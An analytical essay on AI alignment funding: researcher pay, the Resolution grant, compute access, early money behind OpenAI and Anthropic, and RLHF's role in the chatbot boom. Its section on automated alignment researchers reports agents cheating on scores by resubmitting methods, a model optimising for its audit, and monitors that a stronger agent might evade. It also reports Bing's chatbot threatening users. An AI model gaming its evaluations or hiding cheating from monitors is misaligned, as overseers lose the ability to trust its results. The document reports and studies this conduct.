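Job postings give the most current comparison. The university figures below come from two University of California pay scales for research staff, the *Represented Professional Research Series* from July 2026 and the general scale for the same kind of post. Professors are paid on other scales. The nonprofit figures include a spring 2026 advertisement from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, and FAR.AI's posting for a *Research Lead*. The higher nonprofit salaries come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* and 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*. The company figures come from an OpenAI listing for an alignment researcher, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), and a repost of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

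| Employer | Role | Advertised salary | Company shares as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | Assistant researcher, engineering | $128,600–161,500 | No |
| University of California | Highest rank of researcher, general scale | $141,200–257,100 | No |
| Timaeus | Research scientist or engineer | $80,000–200,000 | No |
| FAR.AI | Research lead | $170,000–270,000 | No |
| METR | Technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | No |
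| Resolution | Research scientist | $236,000–930,000 | No |
| Redwood Research | Researcher | $350,000–850,000 | No |
| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher | $295,000–445,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $295,000–500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Alignment scientist or engineer | $350,000–500,000 | Yes |

The best-funded nonprofits now offer salaries as high as the companies do, and sometimes higher. The top of Redwood's salary range is 1.7 times the top of Anthropic's. That comparison overstates Redwood's advantage, because its range covers several levels of experience and a company may advertise its most senior posts separately. But both ranges start at the same salary.

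Pay varies so much among nonprofits that a research lead at FAR.AI, who directs a team, can earn less than the lowest-paid researcher at Redwood. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* found the same inconsistency between these two organisations in an earlier comparison of nonprofit pay, in which the most common figure was about $178,000 in 2023. Kidd, who works at the training programme MATS, suspected that differences in funding were the main cause, though pay policies might also differ. Either explanation suggests that nonprofits don't simply pay a rate set by the market. The two organisations may also hire different people, since FAR.AI recruits around the world and Redwood wants researchers in California.

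FAR.AI seems to have put more of its new money into adding staff. With the $30 million it secured in 2025, it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Redwood also offers high pay outside research. It advertises $250,000–300,000 for an IT administrator, more than the University of California pays all but its most senior research staff.

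Nonprofit pay has probably risen since 2023, but the estimated increase depends on which old job posting is used for comparison. METR offered $158,000–276,000 in one earlier posting and $180,000–420,000 for research engineers in another. Both ends of its current range are about 80% higher than in the first posting, but the top is only 20% higher than in the second. The jobs differ, so neither figure measures a raise for the same work.

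The reasons employers and funders give suggest that they follow market pay rather than set it. METR's *Careers* page lists "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" among the benefits. Coefficient Giving says it encourages larger salary budgets because of competition for talented people, whereas a funder that expected to set the going rate would worry more about driving it up.

### What company shares add

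Frontier AI companies pay in shares and bonuses as well as salary. The shares can be worth far more than the salary, but the job postings don't list their value. If a safety researcher could earn $2 million a year at one of these companies, and $400,000 of that is salary, the other 80% comes from shares and bonuses.

The largest offers came from competition between companies. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this, saying that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. One $100 million package would equal 64% of what Coefficient committed to technical safety research in all of 2025. Alignment funders are very unlikely to have caused these offers, which went to people who could help Meta build better models.

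A nonprofit has no shares to give, so it must make up the difference in cash or recruit people who will accept less, as many will. Shares are risky and often take years to sell, some researchers don't want to own part of a company whose work they consider dangerous, and others want to choose their own subjects. For these people, the relevant comparison is with salaries at universities and other nonprofits, where a philanthropic grant can change the going rate.

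### What $160 million buys Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder so far. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

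About a third of the money is conditional because Resolution can't be sure of finding the staff it wants. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, including mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and engineers. The table below shows how much of the grant 60 people would use in two years at three of Resolution's advertised salary levels, with 30% added for taxes and benefits.

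| Average salary | Staff cost over two years | Left from the $108m base | Left from the full $160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $346,000 (level 4) | $54m | $54m | $106m |
| $451,000 (level 5) | $70m | $38m | $90m |
| $670,000 (level 6) | $105m | $3m | $55m |

The estimated staff costs are too high for the first two years, because Resolution won't have 60 people from the start and some will work outside California. Even so, the base could pay for a large research group and tens of millions of dollars of compute, unless most of the staff are very senior.

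Matching company shares for 60 researchers would cost an extra $96 million a year if each needed another $1.6 million, and the whole base would then last less than ten months after paying level 5 salaries. Resolution says it will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the shares.

The grant also won't pay for large training runs. Resolution plans to run small and medium experiments on its own chips and buy tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, so that models can help with proofs and code. The full $160 million equals less than two days of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, which is $31 billion for the year. A nonprofit with this budget can study how models learn, but it can't train a frontier model in a safer way and compare the results.

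Alignment funding can pay for research that companies neglect. Resolution argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few, mostly experimental approaches, and plans to support several theoretical ones at once. It also wants to be free to warn the public if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies hope. Researchers at a company could have more compute and observe its models during training, but they would not have that independence.

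Resolution is also the best evidence that alignment money has raised pay. Several of its founders came from Timaeus, which in April 2026 was offering $80,000–200,000. The top of that range included a 25% bonus for working in one of Timaeus's main cities. Most capable research scientists will join Resolution at level 3 or 4, which pay $236,000 and $346,000, or 18% and 73% more than the Timaeus maximum. Manifund dates the announcement of Coefficient's grant to July, so the higher offers followed the grant within months.

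Some of these posts are for philosophers, and companies have far fewer openings for them than for engineers. A philosopher starting at level 3 would earn almost as much as a University of California researcher on the second-highest step of the general scale. Company demand can explain that salary only indirectly, through a pay scale that Resolution designed for people with better offers.

Higher pay at one nonprofit can raise costs at others. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could found new organisations, because it will try to recruit some of them. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. The grant is therefore likely to push up pay for senior staff more than for the many graduates of training programmes.

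### Why outside researchers need compute and access

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies need processing power to train and test models and, increasingly, to run AI research assistants. Findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Timaeus was looking for engineers who could extend its experiments to models with about 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

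Most of this compute comes from funders' grants or from the AI industry. Researchers can rent chips and run open models, whose parameters anyone can download, pay for commercial models by the token, or use credits that companies donate. Nvidia's pledge to British researchers is unusually large, but most suppliers sell vastly more to capabilities researchers. Alignment researchers' purchases are too small to noticeably change chip prices.

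Funding doesn't guarantee access to models. Companies sometimes keep their newest models closed to outsiders for months, and commercial customers can't inspect a model's internal workings or training data. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their best models with organisations that lack strong security, and that governments may also influence who gets access. One reason it gives for being large is that many projects can share the cost of security. A small university group could afford its experiments and still not meet the conditions for access.

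Companies also decide which outsiders may examine an unreleased model or visit their premises. Working for a company doesn't guarantee researchers enough compute either. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, but the team still ran short.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

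- agreeing with a user's false belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power covertly
- lying under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- letting a person's demographic group affect the answer
- revealing private information
- exploiting a loophole in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, one set of agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitor, another AI model that could reject it. Each approved method was then used to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions as training data.

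The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a test closed half the gap. They took the geometric mean of the shares from three to five tests, so a method scored zero if at least one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

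According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience (2.5 years on average) and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference to their results.

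Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better with more time and a stronger incentive. In the most striking result, agents closed 85% of the gap on lying and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people. Anthropic says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

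The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is closer to what the experiment tested.

### Whether costs move from salaries to compute

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. The hourly rates exaggerate the saving, because a full automated search used five agents for 48 hours, which cost $960. Its 150 half-hour training runs would add about $225 if a chip rents for $3 an hour, bringing the total to about $1,200, the same as eight hours of one person's time. The search produced about 150 tested methods, at $8 each, while the person produced one untested idea. These figures leave out the monitors, the evaluations and the human work of building the system and choosing reliable tests.

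At these prices, salaries would become a small part of the budget for this kind of research. A researcher earning $451,000 a year who ran ten such teams continuously would spend $1.75 million a year on agents, nearly four times the salary. Anthropic has published the code, so nonprofits can try the same approach.

For harder problems, compute would make up an even larger share of the cost. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix could need a long, expensive test. If each test used 100 chips for a day, 150 attempts would cost about $1.1 million at the same rental price.

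But people still have to check whether the answers are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote before Resolution received its grant, argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was still misaligned. The danger is greatest where no test can settle a question and researchers must rely on judgement. Anthropic avoided that problem in its experiment by choosing failures that already had tests.

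Checking the research can easily cost more than producing it. If a scientist paid $451,000 a year spent two hours on each method, each review would cost about $430, more than 50 times the $8 spent generating and training the method. Reviewing only the few highest-scoring methods would save most of that money but might miss a good method with a mediocre score. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these cases, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

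Timaeus was already describing this change in its spring job posting. It said that carrying out research was no longer the main bottleneck, and it preferred applicants who could supervise AI assistants and check their work. Automation could therefore lower demand for junior researchers who run routine experiments and raise pay for senior ones who can spot mistakes. Compute would make up a larger share of an average project's cost, even as the best supervisors became more expensive.

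Automation may also widen companies' advantage. In another part of the August study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours finding ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised for the audit used for scoring, so the two models are not equally good outside it. A nonprofit could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's permission, however large its grant, because only Anthropic had the early version.

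### How far the effect on pay reaches

The evidence that funders have raised pay is strongest for a few hundred people at AI safety nonprofits. Salaries rose sharply when Timaeus's leaders moved to a better-funded organisation, and pay differences between nonprofits seem to depend partly on their funding.

Demand from companies nevertheless played a large part in raising salaries. OpenAI was advertising $295,000–445,000 plus shares for a misalignment researcher in April 2026, months before Coefficient announced its grant to Resolution. Funders then helped nonprofits pay closer to existing rates.

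Competition from nonprofits may also lead companies to pay their safety staff more. If the companies gave each of the 373 people in Glass.ai's count an extra $200,000 a year, the total would be about $75 million, or about 0.3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent on research and development in 2025. A raise of that size would matter to the recipients and to any nonprofit trying to hire them, but it would barely change the cost of AI research.

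## Whether alignment money and research helped build the AI industry

Alignment funding may have changed the economics of AI research more by helping to start companies that now do much of the spending than by affecting pay or the price of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with money from people who worried about the risks of AI. Alignment researchers also developed much of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into products. If the chatbot boom would have come much later without this money and research, then less than a billion dollars brought forward hundreds of billions in spending.

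### The first gifts to OpenAI

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit with an announced commitment of $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk, who had proposed announcing the $1 billion, and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is about $135 million, or 14% of the announced sum. OpenAI released these figures while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to play down his share.

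Safety was one of several motives behind OpenAI. In its first tax filings, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and that it wanted to help the world build safe AI (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). But the gifts to OpenAI paid for AI research in general, so most of the money doesn't count as alignment funding.

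A modest sum could make a large difference because OpenAI's founders thought talent mattered more than computing power. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever wrote that large computing clusters helped but were less important than the ideas of top people. The nonprofit's expenses reached $51 million in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, OpenAI spent about that much on research and development every day.

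### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In the clearest case of AI safety money going to a frontier AI company, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would pay for. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research.

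Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It gave one of those groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, so the grant probably paid mostly for capabilities research, even though it came from an AI safety budget. The grant equals about 9% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017, by the count in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

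Some people objected to the price, as in the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's grant may have helped OpenAI survive, though it came more than a year after OpenAI's founding and so can't have caused it. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live news report. Sam Altman recalled that OpenAI had very little cash in reserve. If Open Philanthropy paid the $10 million due that year, it supplied about a fifth of the donations.

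Defenders of the grant think that without it, OpenAI would have turned to commercial investors sooner or raised more money from its original donors. Critics answer that AI research is unpredictable, and that with less money, OpenAI would have run fewer experiments and might have had less to show investors. Both sides could be right, since the grant may have had a small chance of making a very large difference.

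### The early investors in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic in early 2021, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million that May. Anthropic (2021) also lists Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors, but does not give the amount each invested.

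Tallinn and Moskovitz were already major donors to AI safety, so safety was probably an important reason for their investment. But they were buying shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million by late 2025. Adding such investments to alignment grants would mix donations with money that the investor may get back many times over.

The second round, in 2022, is harder to classify. Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried and planned to spend it on large-scale computing infrastructure to study the safety of big models. FTX's share is usually estimated at about $500 million, or 86% of the round. Bankman-Fried also financed AI safety grants through the FTX Future Fund, but a stake in a promising AI company could appeal to any investor. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to other investors. Anthropic kept the money,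 whereas some charities had to return their FTX grants.

The table compares the early money with some of what the two companies later raised.

| Money | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit | about $135m | Donations, partly for safety reasons |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI (2017) | $30m | Grant, for influence over safety |
| Anthropic's first round (2021) | $124m | Investment, probably in large part for safety reasons |
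| Anthropic's second round (2022) | $580m | Investment, with mixed motives |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $13.8bn | Commercial |
| Anthropic's stock market listing (2026) | $81.3bn | Commercial |

Microsoft alone invested about 100 times as much in OpenAI as all of its donors gave, and Anthropic's listing raised about 115 times as much as its first two funding rounds combined. The early money therefore matters only if the companies needed it to reach the later stages.

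The gifts to OpenAI also created a possible source of future alignment funding. In October 2025, OpenAI valued the stake held by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, at $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what donors had given. The donors own none of the stake, but the foundation can use it to pay for its AI resilience grants.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to define. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could write a formula that scores one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this problem by learning the formula from people's choices. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, using three steps that run at the same time:

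1. A person watches two clips of the AI system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict the person's choices.
3. The AI system practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores, which produces new clips for people to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple rule. If clip A has a total score of *a* and clip B has a total score of *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

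e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The reward model makes human judgement practical to use, because it can score millions of actions that nobody has watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

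Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was much quicker than showing people two answers at a time.

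In the last stage, the model answered about 31,000 prompts and learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly. A model trained this way can find answers that fool the reward model without being good. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old).

p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, and p_old is the probability that the earlier, imitation-trained model assigns to the same answer. The penalty grows when the new model assigns a high probability to answers the old one would rarely have given. β sets the strength of the penalty.

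### What InstructGPT showed about costs

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The compute needed to produce each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company could run the smaller model for about 1% of the cost. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

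Training also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added 1.8% to the original compute. These figures exclude the contractors' pay, the reward model and failed experiments, though the researchers say the cost of data and experiments was also a fraction of GPT-3's.

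These results don't mean that the small model was more capable. The contractors judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Many of those prompts asked for writing or ideas, and a model can please people on those tasks while failing at harder ones. InstructGPT still made up facts and usually followed harmful instructions.

For a company, though, pleasing customers is worth a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' language tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Alignment researchers had long worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that would discourage companies from making their models safer. InstructGPT's alignment training did lower its scores on some tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data reversed most of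 the drop.

Companies used RLHF and built larger models as well. Such a cheap improvement could in principle have reduced spending on larger models, but a method that makes every model more useful also raises the return on building a bigger one.

### The argument that alignment research sped up AI

By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Critics of RLHF research argue that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted far less public attention. In their view, people who wanted to make AI safer removed an obstacle to selling it and set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

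The argument holds only if RLHF was important to ChatGPT's success, nobody else would have developed it soon, and concern about AI risk caused the research. The method is easier to link to the researchers' own motives than to money from alignment funders. The 2017 paper had six authors, three of whom worked at Google-owned DeepMind, and it appeared only three months after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI was also raising commercial money.

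Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in early 2023. He argued that RLHF had little effect on AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its free, simple chat interface, and thought the public would soon have noticed anyway how good language models had become. He roughly guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

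The evidence is mixed on how much RLHF improves on imitating demonstrations. In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. OpenAI also released two models in 2022 that differed mainly in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning, and Christiano said comparisons between them showed real but modest differences. The two models may also have been trained on different data.

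Critics also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. They believed it had been trained without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives were not good enough for a commercial product. But they were outsiders guessing at how it was trained, and some older models without RLHF had repeated themselves less than Bing did. Poor training could explain Bing's failure as well as the choice of method could.

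One critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano first thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable, then accepted that it could be right if total AI investment was $200–500 billion a year, since ChatGPT would have raised the total by only 2–5%. He thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

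Even a short delay involves a lot of money when spending is growing this fast. The four big technology companies' capex grew by about 64% in 2025, to $410 billion. If the whole increase had started a week later, their 2025 capex would have been about $4 billion lower, which is seven times what the main funders gave to AI safety that year. A 16-week delay would have lowered it by about $58 billion. These figures assume that RLHF affected the timing of the entire boom, which is doubtful. Most of the money would also still have been spent later.

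### Whether others would have found the method

Christiano and colleagues built on earlier research on learning from human preferences. They cite work going back to at least 2011 and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make the method work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

That makes it likely somebody else would have taken the next step, but it doesn't show when. Researchers with safety motives also did much of the work to apply the method to language models. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a larger team for this at OpenAI in 2018. Critics point out that other companies had produced little in this area before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

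Christiano replies that companies would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. John Schulman, whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Critics doubt that Schulman is a good example, because he also cared about safety. But any company with a capable language model and dissatisfied customers would have had a strong incentive to develop RLHF. RLHF research therefore probably brought better chatbots forward by months, or perhaps a year or two, rather than making them possible.

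If others would have developed RLHF at about the same time without this research, the research also did little good. Its supporters can't defend it on those grounds and also credit it with more truthful chatbots. Christiano avoids this contradiction by arguing that the early work had little commercial value but let safety researchers start sooner on harder problems, such as how to supervise a model when people can't judge its answers. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models as small as GPT-3. Starting before larger models were available therefore helped less than he had hoped.

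Christiano thinks a stronger criticism than the one about RLHF is that people worried about safety helped train large language models at all. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, worked on GPT-3 with several colleagues who later joined Anthropic. If these people entered AI research only because they were concerned about its risks, their effect on capabilities could be larger than that of any one method. There is little evidence about what they would have done instead.

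### Whether commercial money would have come anyway

OpenAI's founders were planning to raise money as a company well before OpenAI had a successful product. According to notes OpenAI published from a September 2017 call, Musk said it was a top priority to figure out how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would still be essentially philanthropic. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than seven times the total donors had given.

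Google did not need alignment donors to build a chatbot. It already owned DeepMind, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for reasons unrelated to alignment. Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the money and staff to build a chatbot, though it might have released one later than it did.

The case for a decisive effect is stronger for Anthropic. None of the investors it named in its first two rounds was a conventional venture capital firm, and in 2021 it told investors to expect research in the near term. The two rounds raised $704 million, at most about a tenth of the $7 billion or more that Anthropic had raised by January 2025. But most of the rest came after investors had seen from ChatGPT how much money a language model could make.

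Other investors might have funded Anthropic, because its founding team had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more compute and data. Those investors would probably have wanted a product sooner. If nobody had invested, many of the founders could have stayed at OpenAI or moved to Google, and those companies would have benefited from their work. Anthropic therefore added less to total AI spending than its own budget suggests, unless competition from Anthropic pushed its rivals to spend more.

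### Whether safety-minded companies improved the industry

The early donors and investors hoped to change how companies develop AI, and some results are visible. By 2022 Anthropic had published research on how language models work internally and released data that other laboratories could use to train models to be helpful and harmless. A company with purely commercial aims would have had less reason to give that data to competitors.

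Any effect of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Defenders of the grant say that he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but they don't identify a decision he changed. To count the seat as a success, they would have to show that OpenAI would have been less careful without him.

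Later events suggest that any influence was limited. OpenAI's alignment team never received the compute it expected, and the company removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Gioino cites Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, who fears the change will make it harder to hold the boards responsible for safety. But the wording of a tax form is weak evidence of what a company does, and OpenAI still mentions safety when it describes its mission elsewhere.

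Commercial investors had more power to set terms. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion in OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company restructured into a more conventional one. After the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held 27%, although the nonprofit's board still controlled the business.
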